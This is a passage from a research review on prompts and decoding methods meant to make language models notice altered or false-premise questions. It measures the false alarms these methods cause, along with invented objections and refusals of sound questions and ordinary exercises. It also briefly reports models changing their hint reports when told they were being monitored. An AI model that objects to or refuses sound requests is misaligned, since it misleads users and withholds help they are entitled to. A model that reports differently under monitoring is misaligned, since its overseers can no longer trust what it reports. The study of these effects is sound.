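The same effect appears on the altered questions that have no solution. RoR-Bench has 32 of them among its text problems, and without help no model recognised more than 14% as unsolvable. With a promise in the prompt that the question was correct, GPT-4.5 improved from 13.13% to 30.63% and Gemini 2.0 Pro from 9.38% to 26.88%, although such a promise might be expected to lower the scores. Both gained 17.5 points, but Gemini lost more than twice that on sound questions, which is consistent with it merely objecting more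 readily. GPT-4.5 lost only 1.9 points on sound questions, so it apparently did get better at telling them from unsolvable ones.

Part of Gemini's improvement came from reading altered questions more accurately, not from objecting to them. Subtracting the unsolvable questions from the total shows that its accuracy on the other 126 altered questions rose from about 24% to 33%. A complaint about the wording would rarely match the reference answer to these questions, so Gemini must have correctly read some alterations it had previously missed. The same instruction also made it much more likely to reject sound questions.

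These scores can't be converted into d′ because accuracy doesn't measure the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. A model can detect an alteration and still get the new answer wrong, or it can fail an ordinary question through bad arithmetic.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a retest of the instruction with newer ones. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reused the benchmark's text problems with five prompts of its own, but gave models only the altered versions. That suits a study of reliance on memorised answers, but the results can't show whether Gemini's behaviour was typical of models at the time or peculiar to one model.

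### Asking a model to check the premises

Wagner (2026) provides the most direct evidence, in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, because he counted objections instead of correct answers. His questions came from CREPE, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". About a quarter of them assume something false, and annotators have marked which. The sound and flawed questions come from the same forum and period, so a model can't easily tell them apart by style or vocabulary.

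Wagner chose 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones, and wrote down his hypotheses before running the test. He gave them all to Llama-3.1-8B under two prompts. One asked for an answer. The other added that if a question contained a false assumption, the model should "briefly point out what is wrong with it instead of answering". A program searched the replies for explicit denials of a premise.

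With the plain prompt, the model never objected. When asked to check, it objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. Wagner tested Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, and it objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

The formulas from the first section turn these rates into measures of discrimination and threshold. For Llama, z(74%) ≈ 0.64 and z(57%) ≈ 0.18, so

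$$d' \approx 0.64 - 0.18 \approx 0.47$$

after rounding, and the same calculation for Qwen gives 0.71 − 0.77 ≈ −0.07.

| With the request to check premises | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 57% | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 78% | −0.07 | −0.74 |

With samples of 120, the estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.80 for Llama and from −0.42 to 0.28 for Qwen. Llama probably distinguishes the two kinds of question slightly, and there's no sign that Qwen does. Both thresholds are below zero, meaning the models objected even with little evidence of a problem.

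One invented objection was "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Neosporin is an ointment that contains three antibiotics, so the objection would have misled a person who asked a sensible question about it. Another was that drivers don't have to use headlights during the day, which is true in many places and false in others. A few of the "sound" questions may have contained a doubtful assumption that the annotators let pass, which would make the actual false-alarm rate somewhat lower than the measured one. The search program has the opposite effect, lowering the measured rate because it misses denials that aren't explicit.

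Comparing the request with the plain prompt can't show whether it improved the models' discrimination, because d′ can't be measured for a model that never objects. But Wagner also asked the models directly whether each question rested on a false premise, and recorded the probability of the answer "no". From these probabilities he calculated an AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false-premise question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Llama scored 0.65 and Qwen 0.64, where random guessing would score 0.5.

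If the two bell curves are equally wide, an AUROC converts into d′ as follows:

$$d' = \sqrt{2} \times z(\text{AUROC})$$

This gives about 0.54 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Llama's 0.47 under the request is close to 0.54, so the request seems to have made the model act on what little it could already detect, without helping it detect more. Wagner likewise concludes that the instruction "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge" for Llama. Qwen did worse than its direct answers suggest it could.

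Qwen's answers also depended heavily on the form of the request. When asked directly whether a sound question had a false premise, it gave "no" an average probability of 0.93. When told to point out false assumptions if there were any, it claimed to find one in 78% of the same kind of question. The model seems to have treated the conditional request as an order to find something.

The hit rates overstate the models' success, because an objection to a false premise can itself be wrong. Wagner compared the replies with the corrections in CREPE, using a program that judges whether one statement follows from another. Only 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises passed this test. The real share may be higher, since the program probably missed some good corrections that used different words, but some replies clearly replaced one error with another.

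These are small models, compressed to run on a laptop, and larger ones may judge premises better. The false alarms also depend on which questions get the request. They fell sharply when Wagner chose those questions with a detector that reads the model's internal state. This result supports adjusting the push to each input.

### Pictures that are not illusions

RoR-Bench also contains 57 pairs of questions about images, usually illustrations of famous visual effects. One image shows a stack of identical shaded diamonds. The ordinary question is whether the diamonds as a whole seem to get darker from top to bottom, and the answer is yes. The altered question is whether each individual diamond does, and the answer is no, because each one gets darker toward the top.

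Yan and colleagues tested 15 models on these questions, two of them both with and without extended thinking. On average, the literal-reading instruction raised accuracy on altered questions by 3.7 points and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.00. Individual models' accuracy, however, changed substantially.

| Accuracy on images (%), without → with the instruction | Ordinary | Altered |
|---|---|---|
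| GPT-4.5 | 91.23 → 77.19 | 17.89 → 40.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.91 → 53.68 | 30.17 → 35.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.53 → 79.65 | 30.53 → 26.67 |
| Nova Pro | 60.35 → 70.17 | 51.58 → 36.14 |
| SenseChat-Vision | 56.84 → 72.63 | 37.19 → 38.94 |

GPT-4.5 more than doubled its score on altered questions but gave the equivalent of eight fewer correct answers on ordinary ones. Nova Pro improved on the ordinary questions and got worse on the altered ones. In the full table, accuracy on ordinary images fell in ten rows, and in nine of those it rose on altered images. Accuracy on ordinary images rose in seven rows, four of which show a drop on altered images.

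One would expect such trade-offs if the instruction mainly changed how readily a model departs from the usual answer. It is unclear why it would push some models one way and some the other. With only 57 pairs, shifts of a few points could also be noise, but the larger shifts of GPT-4.5 and Nova Pro could not.

Another experiment shows how strongly a prompt can suggest a trick that isn't there. For *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) took ten well-known illusions and drew a look-alike for each in which appearance and reality agree. For example, two circles look different in size because they are, or lines look crooked because they are. He also drew simpler controls, such as two plain lines of unequal length.

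Of the eight models Ullman tested, the three strongest (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) treated most of the look-alikes as illusions even when he asked a neutral question. When he put "In the following visual illusion" before the question, they reported an illusion in all or nearly all of the look-alikes and did much worse on the plain controls. The five weaker models changed little, mostly because they had already done badly with the neutral question.

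The experiment supports the narrow point that mentioning a trick can make a model report one, even in a picture of two lines. It does not show a failed fix, because the added words push a model toward the usual answer to the famous picture, which is wrong for the altered look-alikes. The added words also falsely call the picture an illusion, which gives a model that believes its user some reason to do the same. The experiment used only ten drawings of each kind, and the models are now old.

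In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested current models on a much larger scale. He drew 25 illusions in three forms: the illusion itself, a version with the misleading parts reversed, and a control without them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them seem unequal. Reversing the arrowheads makes the other line seem longer, so a model that is merely biased toward answering "top" can be detected because it gives the same answer to both versions.

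Each form had four drawings in different colours and sizes, making 300 images in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without thinking, answered questions about every image under eight instructions. The instructions ranged from a false statement about the picture to the true answer. Those in between included, in order, a neutral question, a warning not to be fooled by appearances, and the name of the illusion. The models gave 460,800 answers in all.

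The warning made the models give the illusion answer less often, particularly when they could think first. Telling them that the picture was an illusion, or which illusion it was, did not reduce these answers. The most effective instruction was to give the physical fact, such as which line "is actually longer". It cut the share of illusion answers to 13% for Haiku without thinking and to 3% or less in the other three settings.

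The warning may not have been an improvement, because the question was still which line *looks* longer, and to a person one of them does. A model that switches to "same" after the warning is right about the lines' actual lengths but arguably no longer answers the question.

The most useful images here are controls in which one line really is 10% longer or one disc really is larger. If warnings make models suspicious, a warned model should sometimes call these unequal lines equal. With the neutral question, Haiku without thinking chose the right side in 77% of cases and the other settings did so in 99 to 100%, so accuracy could have dropped a long way. Watanabe doesn't report the figures for the warning, but he has released every response, so anyone could calculate them.

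For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer on the controls nearly every time. They called a set of rings a spiral even without the twist that makes the rings look like one, and reported a triangle among shapes that no longer suggested it. These answers came in response to the neutral question, before any warning, so they show ordinary prior override rather than harm caused by a fix.

The false statements are partly comparable to Ullman's experiment. On the controls, Watanabe told the models that a randomly chosen side was slightly larger and then asked which looked larger. When Sonnet named a side, it chose the one described as larger about 84% of the time. Haiku with thinking off tended to name the other side. So a false description can still change at least one current model's report of a plain picture, although Watanabe's prompt named a specific side instead of hinting at a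 trick.

### Prompts that nobody tried on the original puzzles

No one has run other corrective prompts through the test that revealed the problem in Gemini. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. In one altered version, a prisoner must measure out four litres with jugs to escape, but one jug already holds exactly four litres, so he can leave at once.

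Their prompt is far stricter than the one in RoR-Bench. It tells the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the result. It also forbids outside knowledge, memorised solutions, assumptions about unstated information and "standard" interpretations that the problem doesn't state. If information is missing, the model may reply that it cannot solve the problem and say what is missing.

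| Accuracy on the 149 altered puzzles (%) | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7 | 56.4 |
| Phi | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| LLaMA | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 |
| Mistral | 22.1 | 27.5 |

All five models improved, by 7 to 15 puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no scores for the 25 unaltered puzzles with this prompt, so we don't know whether it made the models worse at those.

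There are reasons to expect that warnings and literal-reading instructions will make models suspicious of sound questions. Some of the rules were added after models assumed standard values, such as the strength of gravity, that a problem hadn't given. But many ordinary physics exercises leave that value out because students know it. A model that followed the rules would have to refuse these exercises, much as Gemini refused to discuss fairness without a definition. Whether a model should fill such gaps depends on what the person meant, but most people who set an exercise about a falling ball don't expect to be told that it can't be solved.

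Yan and colleagues left a similar gap when they combined the literal-reading instruction with a worked example, because they didn't test the combination on solvable questions. The example was another problem that had no solution. GPT-4o's score on unsolvable questions rose from 5.63% to 46.88%, and GPT-4.5's from 13.13% to 58.13%, the largest improvements in the paper. But an example whose answer is "no solution" could also lead the model to repeat that answer when a question is solvable.

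The omission is understandable because both papers were meant to measure how badly models handle altered puzzles, and the fixes were secondary. But it makes the gains hard to interpret. Leading models already solved nearly all of the unaltered puzzles in *Phantom Recall*, so a stricter prompt could hardly have raised their scores there. Asking each model 25 more questions would have shown whether the prompt lowered them.

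## The case that adjusting the push to each input removes most of the harm

A request to check premises would do no harm if the model received it only with questions that have a false premise. Likewise, CAD would do no harm if α were zero wherever the model already had the right answer. Wang and colleagues and several other groups therefore blame the harm on applying the same push to every input. They estimate how strongly the text conflicts with the prior for each input, or even each word, and scale the push accordingly.

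The strongest version of this argument accepts that no single strength of push, α, suits every input. If one question needs an α above 0.33 and another is answered wrongly once α reaches 0.11, a method that chooses α for each question can still get both right. How much harm remains depends on how well the method recognises the inputs that need a push.

### COIECD: sorting the candidate words

COIECD, the method in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), sorts the candidate words at every step into conflicting and non-conflicting ones. It relies on the observation that the surprise of words in natural text stays within a narrow band. A word's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, and the entropy H is the average surprise under the model's predicted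 distribution. If a passage agrees with what the model learned in training, the model could have generated it, so the surprise of its words should stay in the band.

For each candidate *w*, the program computes

$$-\log p_{\text{text}}(w) - H_{\text{prior}}$$

and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. Words with very large or very small shares count as conflicting. At the authors' setting for questions, conflicting words get CAD's score at α = 1, and all others keep their ordinary probability.

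The published formula has an odd consequence. H is the same number for every candidate, so it cancels when the program computes the shares, and each share is simply proportional to 1/p_text(*w*). The test therefore doesn't use the prior at all. In practice, it asks whether any other word has more than a quarter of the top word's probability once the text is in the prompt. If so, the top word and its close rivals count as conflicting. (So do the very least likely words.)

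This test works on both invented examples from the first section. With the World Cup document, "Two" has a probability of 0.50 and "Three" has 0.40, so both count as conflicting and CAD selects "Three". With the Dumbledore passage, "Michael Gambon" has 0.80 and "Richard Harris" has only 0.15, so the model uses ordinary decoding and answers "Michael Gambon".

In Yuan and colleagues' own tests of FLAN-T5-3B on Natural Questions, CAD lowered exact match from 46.0% to 38.9%, while COIECD raised it to 48.8%. But when Wang and colleagues ran COIECD with Llama3-70B, it scored lower than ordinary decoding on both their conflicting passages (50.8% compared with 51.6%) and their non-conflicting ones (83.6% compared with 88.2%).

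### ConfCD: setting the strength from confidence

Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, run the model three times at each step: without a passage, with a relevant one and with an irrelevant one. Wang and colleagues call the method ConfCD. It combines the logits as

$$\text{logit}_{\text{no passage}} + \alpha\,(\text{logit}_{\text{relevant}} - \text{logit}_{\text{irrelevant}})$$

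Both passages change the style and format of the reply, so the subtraction removes many of the incidental changes that CAD amplifies.

The strength of the push, α, depends on the probability of the model's top word, which is C without a passage and C_R with the relevant passage. If C is higher than C_R, α is 1 − C. Otherwise, α is C_R. For example, if C is 0.9 and C_R is 0.6, α is only 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed α of 1 on five large models. On Natural Questions, the fixed strength scored 0.5 to 3.2 points above ordinary decoding with the passage for all five models, while the adaptive rule scored 0.8 to 4.3 points below it for four of them. But on TriviaQA, the adaptive rule beat ordinary decoding for all five.

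This is probably because ConfCD starts from the model's answer from memory, so a small α leaves that answer nearly intact. Without a passage, Llama-2 70B could answer 79.7% of the questions from TriviaQA but only 37.9% of those from Natural Questions. The fixed version is also much milder than CAD at the same α. If the irrelevant passage has little effect on the model, the first and last terms cancel at α = 1, which leaves ordinary decoding with the relevant passage.

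### AdaCAD: setting the strength from the size of the disagreement

AdaCAD, Wang and colleagues' own method, keeps CAD's formula but computes a new α at every step. The strength is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the text, a measure of distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. If m(*w*) is the average of a word's two probabilities, then

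$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p_{\text{text}}(w)\log_2\frac{p_{\text{text}}(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p_{\text{prior}}(w)\log_2\frac{p_{\text{prior}}(w)}{m(w)}$$

Here is one step for the World Cup example, with all the remaining words treated as one.

| | Without the document | With the document | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| "Three" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

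The first sum is about 0.082 and the second about 0.107, so α ≈ 0.095. "Two" now scores 0.50 × (0.50/0.80)^0.095 ≈ 0.48, and "Three" scores 0.40 × (0.40/0.10)^0.095 ≈ 0.46. AdaCAD closes most of the gap between the two answers but still chooses "Two", because "Three" wins here only if α is above about 0.12. If the document had moved the probabilities slightly further, to 0.48 and 0.42, α would have been 0.106, and "Three" would have won.

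For the Dumbledore example, α is about 0.06. "Michael Gambon" scores 0.79 and "Richard Harris" 0.18, so the right answer survives easily.

AdaCAD corrected an error on a real question about how many steps the CN Tower has. The passage mentions 1,776 steps to the main deck and 2,579 to the level above it. Llama3-70B answered 1,776 from memory, and ordinary decoding and COIECD gave the same number. CAD went off topic and wrote about people who had climbed the stairs. AdaCAD gave the correct answer, 2,579.

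On the edited passages, AdaCAD scored 62.8% on conflicting ones and 86.4% on non-conflicting ones. Compared with ordinary decoding, it gained 11.2 points on the conflicting passages and lost 1.8 on the non-conflicting ones, while CAD gained 28 and lost 24. AdaCAD thus removed more than nine tenths of CAD's net harm but lost three fifths of its benefit. On a mixture with equal numbers of both kinds of passage, AdaCAD did better, averaging 74.6% to CAD's 71.8%.

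The strength responded to conflict, though not sharply. Its highest value within an answer averaged 0.45 on conflicting passages and 0.28 on non-conflicting ones, where the ideal was zero.

Most of the harm also disappeared on ordinary question sets. The table gives the change in average accuracy relative to ordinary decoding on the five question sets from the tuning experiment, calculated from Wang and colleagues' individual scores.

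| Change in points | CAD, α = 1 | COIECD | ConfCD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | −9.1 | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.7 |
| Llama3-8B | −19.6 | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama3-70B | −18.0 | −1.9 | −5.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −27.6 | −7.5 | −14.5 | +0.7 |

AdaCAD was the only method that stayed within a point of ordinary decoding for every model. With Llama3-8B, it also beat CAD with a tuned strength on all five sets, by 3.4 points on average, without needing any tuning. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 points over ordinary decoding, but nearly all of it comes from the conflicting passages of NQ-SWAP, so a user with ordinary questions would have noticed almost no difference.

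AdaCAD did help with summaries. With Llama3-70B, it raised the factual-accuracy score on CNN-DM from 91.4 to 95.0, whereas CAD lowered it slightly. But Wang and colleagues kept α at 0.3 or above for summaries, because the divergence tended to be small at the start of a text, so the push was only partly adaptive.

### CoCoA: several signals and an unexplained result

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that one measure of distance is too crude, so they combine three signals:

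- D, the Rényi divergence between the two distributions, set so that it reacts to changes among unlikely words
- ΔH, the drop in entropy when the text is added, which shows how much more certain the model has become
- m, the top word's lead over the second word when the model has the text

Their two formulas for combining the signals simplify to

$$\lambda = \sigma(5\ln m - D - \Delta H)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The new probabilities are then proportional to p_prior^(1−λ) × p_text^λ.

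This is the family of methods from the section on fixed strength, with λ in place of τ. Since λ can't exceed 1, the published formula never pushes beyond ordinary decoding and can only move back toward the prior. Khandelwal and colleagues write that strong conflict brings λ closer to 1, but D has a minus sign in the formula, so more disagreement lowers λ. Because m is at most 1 and D is never negative, the text gets at most half the weight whenever it makes the model more certain.

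A formula like this can't correct an answer when both runs prefer the same wrong word. Yet Khandelwal and colleagues report 88.3% for Llama3-70B on NQ-SWAP, compared with 55.7% for ordinary decoding. Jiang and colleagues examined the public code and found that it uses a different formula, which fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a separate push toward the text, for a total τ of 1.5. This is the same as CAD at α = 0.5, so the push doesn't adapt to each input.

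Jiang and colleagues also reran CoCoA, and their results point the opposite way from the original ones.

| Llama3-8B accuracy (%), ordinary decoding → CoCoA | Khandelwal and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 → 49.3 | 31.6 → 22.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.7 → 90.4 | 54.4 → 39.0 |
| HotpotQA | 51.4 → 51.0 | 18.6 → 10.6 |
| TabMWP | 52.2 → 62.8 | 29.5 → 25.1 |

The set-ups clearly differ, since even ordinary decoding scores much lower in the rerun. Khandelwal and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' passages and scoring programs. Jiang and colleagues used their own prompts, cut answers off after 32 tokens and required an exact match. These choices could turn a small gain into a loss if CoCoA makes answers longer.

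The difference between the paper and the code explains only part of the gap. For Llama2-13B, the rerun's CoCoA scores match those of CAD at α = 0.5 to two decimal places on correction, resistance and agreement cases. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the CoCoA scores are far lower than CAD's at α = 0.5, so the program must have done something other than apply CAD at that strength to these two models.

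The code doesn't explain the original gains either. In Wang and colleagues' tuning experiment, CAD with α = 0.5 scored only about 47% on both HotpotQA and TabMWP. If CoCoA were the same method, it should have scored about the same given the same passages and scoring, but it scored 51.0% and 62.8%. These gains are weak evidence for adaptive decoding until someone reproduces them.

### ARR: allowing a move back toward the prior

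Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing or ARR, first chooses a direction and then a distance. If the model's top word has a higher probability with the text than without it, ARR pushes beyond ordinary decoding, as CAD does. Otherwise, it moves back toward the prior. The distance s is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in AdaCAD, so

$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the text raises the top probability} \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

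In the Dumbledore example, the passage lowers the top probability from 0.90 to 0.80, so ARR sets τ to about 0.94 and keeps the right answer. But the World Cup document also lowers the top probability, from 0.80 to 0.50, so ARR again moves toward the prior and slightly raises the probability of "Two".

This will usually happen in the cases for which Shi and colleagues designed CAD. There, the model still ranks its old, wrong answer first after reading a text that contradicts it, but normally gives that answer a lower probability than before. The top probability has therefore fallen, and ARR relies on the prior when that happens.

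In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on four ordinary question sets and their own benchmark, which has equal numbers of correction, resistance and agreement cases. The agreement cases, which the model can answer without the passage, measure overcorrection most directly here.

| Exact match (%): ordinary decoding / AdaCAD / ARR | All five benchmarks | Four ordinary sets | Agreement cases |
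|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.4 / 32.1 / 40.6 | 33.5 / 31.5 / 35.4 | 64.8 / 48.5 / 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 / 34.6 / 36.7 | 30.8 / 28.6 / 29.9 | 82.8 / 83.3 / 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 / 41.5 / 44.7 | 41.5 / 38.2 / 40.1 | 86.0 / 82.3 / 88.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 42.2 / 42.3 / 42.3 | 37.6 / 37.9 / 36.7 | 93.8 / 93.3 / 93.8 |

AdaCAD averaged 2 to 3.5 points below ordinary decoding for three of the four models. This is worse than in Wang and colleagues' tests, though still far better than CAD, which lost 14 to 32 points. On agreement cases, AdaCAD did little harm to three models but lowered Llama3-8B's score by 16 points. These results are consistent with the view that adaptive strength removes most of CAD's harm, but not with the stronger claim that it makes the method safe to leave on.

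ARR matched or beat ordinary decoding on the overall average for every model except Qwen, where it scored 0.3 points lower. However, a third of the fifth benchmark consists of resistance cases, where returning to the prior is correct. On the four ordinary benchmarks, ARR trailed ordinary decoding by about a point for three of the four models.

These averages include a large loss on Natural Questions, where ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.35% to 48.38%, while raising it on TriviaQA from 39.15% to 44.90%. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the drop. A plausible reason is that a good passage often offers several ways to begin an answer, which can lower the top probability even when the model has interpreted the passage correctly. ARR then falls back on Qwen's memory, which may be worse for these questions than for trivia. ARR also lowered scores on Natural Questions for Mistral-7B,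 Llama2-13B and all four instruction-trained models.

ARR therefore introduces a new kind of overcorrection, in which the model discards what it has correctly read. The clearest example is the instruction-trained Llama2-13B, which lost 17.8 points on correction cases when ARR was applied.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a fixed mixture with τ = 0.75, which always leans slightly toward the prior. On agreement cases, it was about as safe as ARR, and for Llama3-8B it scored higher, at 81.75%. On correction cases, it scored 4.5 points lower than ARR for Llama3-8B and 12 to 22 points lower for the other models. This is good evidence for adjusting the push, because the fixed setting could protect correct answers about as well as ARR did only by giving up more of the cases where the model needed the text.

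The size of each adjustment mattered too. When Jiang and colleagues kept ARR's choice of direction but fixed the distance at 0.5, Qwen's average on the ordinary sets fell from 40.1% to 37.8%.

### A probe that decides when to check premises

The same idea works with instructions, with the program choosing which questions get the corrective sentence. Wagner tested this with his earlier request to point out false assumptions. That request had made both of his models object to more than half of the sound questions.

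He trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that estimates whether a question is sound from the numbers inside the model after it has processed the question. He tested it on 240 questions that it hadn't seen in training, half of them with a false premise. He added the request to check to the 35% that the probe rated most suspicious and used the plain prompt for the rest. As a control, he also added the request to a randomly chosen 35%.

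| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, every question | 74% | 57% | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random choice | 26% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe | 42% | 14% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, every question | 76% | 78% | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random choice | 27% | 27% | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 41% | 16% | 0.77 | 0.61 |

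For Llama with the probe, z(42%) ≈ −0.20 and z(14%) ≈ −1.08, so d′ ≈ 0.88. False alarms fell by three quarters, and the rise in d′ shows that Llama didn't just become more reluctant to object in general. With 120 questions of each kind, the 95% interval for Llama's d′ is about 0.52 to 1.24, which overlaps with the interval for the unguided request. For Qwen, the two intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is clearer.

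Both models also lost a large share of their hits, and now missed more than half of the false premises. Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of the objections, but his figures show a smaller gain. The share of objections aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%, and the ratio of hits to false alarms rose from 1.3 to 3.

Nearly all of the discrimination came from the probe. It selected 84 of the 240 questions to receive the request, and Llama objected to about 67 of those, so the request still made the model object to most of them. The probe's AUROC for Llama was 0.73, which converts to a d′ of about 0.87, almost exactly the d′ of the whole procedure. A better detector should therefore improve the results almost proportionally.

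Building such a detector may be difficult. On SelfAware, another collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, Wagner's probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that used only the questions' words reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions were about different subjects from the answerable ones. On the Reddit questions, where both kinds come from the same source, the word classifier fell to 0.59 and the probes to about 0.7. Tests with artificial questions can make a detector look much better than it would be in use.

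### Conflict does not show which side is right

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so swapping the predictions made with and without the text doesn't change it. It measures how much the two predictions differ, not which is correct. AdaCAD always pushes toward the text, so for a given divergence it pushes as hard toward a false document as toward a true one.

Jiang and colleagues tested four signals for telling whether the text or the prior was right. Checking whether the two runs preferred different words was barely better than chance. A large divergence did better, and the two comparisons of confidence did best, which is why ARR uses one. But confidence is an unreliable sign of correctness. A model can have high confidence when given a clear, well-written falsehood, and low confidence when given a correct text that mentions several possibilities.

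Defenders of AdaCAD can answer that someone who wants the prompt followed literally doesn't need to know whether the prompt or the model's prior is right. In an altered puzzle, the text defines the problem, so there is no reason to trust the prior over it. To follow such a prompt literally, it is enough to detect that the model has failed to account for the text.

The divergence doesn't detect this either, because it measures how far the text has already moved the model. Suppose a passage takes a model from 90% confidence in the wrong answer to 90% confidence in the right one. Ordinary decoding now succeeds, but the divergence is about 0.53, so AdaCAD pushes more than five times as hard as in the World Cup example, where the model is still wrong. If the text has no effect on the model, the two runs are identical and the strength is zero. AdaCAD therefore tends to push hardest when the text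 has already changed the model's answer.

The results on correction cases fit this account. Ordinary decoding already got most of these cases right, and a push toward a right answer can still make that answer the wrong length. AdaCAD lowered the scores of all four base models, including Qwen2.5-7B (from 89.5% to 81.25%) and Llama3-8B (from 59.5% to 51.5%).

### Access to probabilities and internal states

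Like CAD, these decoding methods don't work with models that return only text. It also isn't obvious how to apply them to an altered puzzle, which contains no separate passage to remove. The probe needs even more access, because its input comes from the numbers inside the model.

Routing can be used more widely than the probe. A user of a closed model could first ask it whether a question rests on a false premise, and add the request to check only if the model says yes. Wagner's direct questions to the models, which he didn't use for routing, suggest that this would work less well than the probe. Their AUROC was only about 0.65, and even that relies on the exact probability of "yes" or "no", which carries more information than a plain answer. Qwen called questions sound so often that this method would probably have sent few of the false premises to be checked.

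## The case that capable or trained models pay little

A third view is that a push can make a model flag sound questions as flawed, but only because the model is weak or the prompt is crude. RoR-Bench gives this some support, since the literal-reading instruction did not lower o1's or o3-mini's scores on ordinary puzzles in the main test. Signal detection theory also suggests why capability might matter. The better a model tells altered inputs from ordinary ones, the further its threshold for flagging them can fall before false alarms become common. With the threshold halfway between the two bell curves, a model with a d′ of 0.5 flags 60% of altered inputs and 40% of ordinary ones. A model with a d′ of 4 flags 98% of altered inputs and 2% of ordinary ones.

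### Short notices about trick questions

Andrew Mayne, who writes about prompting, defends this view from experience. In *Mini Prompts for Trick Questions and Nonsense Inputs*, he recalls models giving earnest answers to questions such as why it is important to eat socks after meditating. He found that a sentence or two at the start of the prompt often prevented this. In one version, he warns the model that some questions may make no sense and ends with "Before you answer, determine whether the question makes sense or not." Mayne writes that such notices also fixed some failures on altered questions that papers had presented as hard to solve. He also says developers can easily train the behaviour into a model without making it worse at normal questions.

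This is a practitioner's account, and Mayne gives no measurements of how often the notices worked or how they affected ordinary questions. His socks example is also an easy case because hardly any sensible question resembles it, whereas an altered puzzle may differ from the original by only a few words.

An instruction to look for something can lead models to report it when it isn't there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models would admit to seeing hints planted in questions. When told explicitly to report hints, the models acknowledged all of them, but they also reported hints in 150 of 220 trials (68%) that contained none. Telling the models in stronger terms that someone was monitoring them avoided these false reports, according to the paper, but raised the acknowledgement rate by at most 6.3 points, to 39.5%.

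*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) describes a failure that fits the third view well. When the small model Gemma-4-E2B had to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before replying, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The labelling task seems to have been too hard for the model. A lower threshold can't explain the results, because it would have led the model to reject more contradictory questions. Madiraju cautions that this was one prompt on one model.

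### Few false alarms without a warning

Chen, Wu and Chang, who built *RPCBench*, gave eleven models 400 matched pairs of recommendation requests. In the ordinary version of one request, a user wants brunch at ten on Sunday and asks whether a certain restaurant will be open. In the flawed version, the user says the restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives, although the supplied data list its Sunday hours.

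The models objected to only 24 of 4,400 ordinary requests (0.55%) and caught 2,176 of 4,400 flawed ones (49.45%). Chen and colleagues also calculate a paired score, which credits a model only if it objects to the flawed request and accepts the ordinary one. A model that always or never objects scores zero, and one that objects at random half the time scores about 25%. The eleven models scored 49.05% overall, which is close to the share of flawed requests they caught because they so rarely objected to ordinary ones.

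These results are good evidence that the models weren't objecting indiscriminately. They don't show what a warning would do, because RPCBench tests whether models find the flaw without being asked to look for one. The ordinary requests may also have been unusually easy to accept, because two language models wrote them to be fully supported by the supplied data and to have a single correct answer, which real requests often don't have.

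The same pattern appears in a much weaker model. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use on its devices. It refused one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%). It confidently made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a fact about something that doesn't exist. The paper doesn't describe a warning prompt either.

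| Without a warning | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPCBench, eleven models together | 49.5% | 0.5% | 2.53 | 1.28 |
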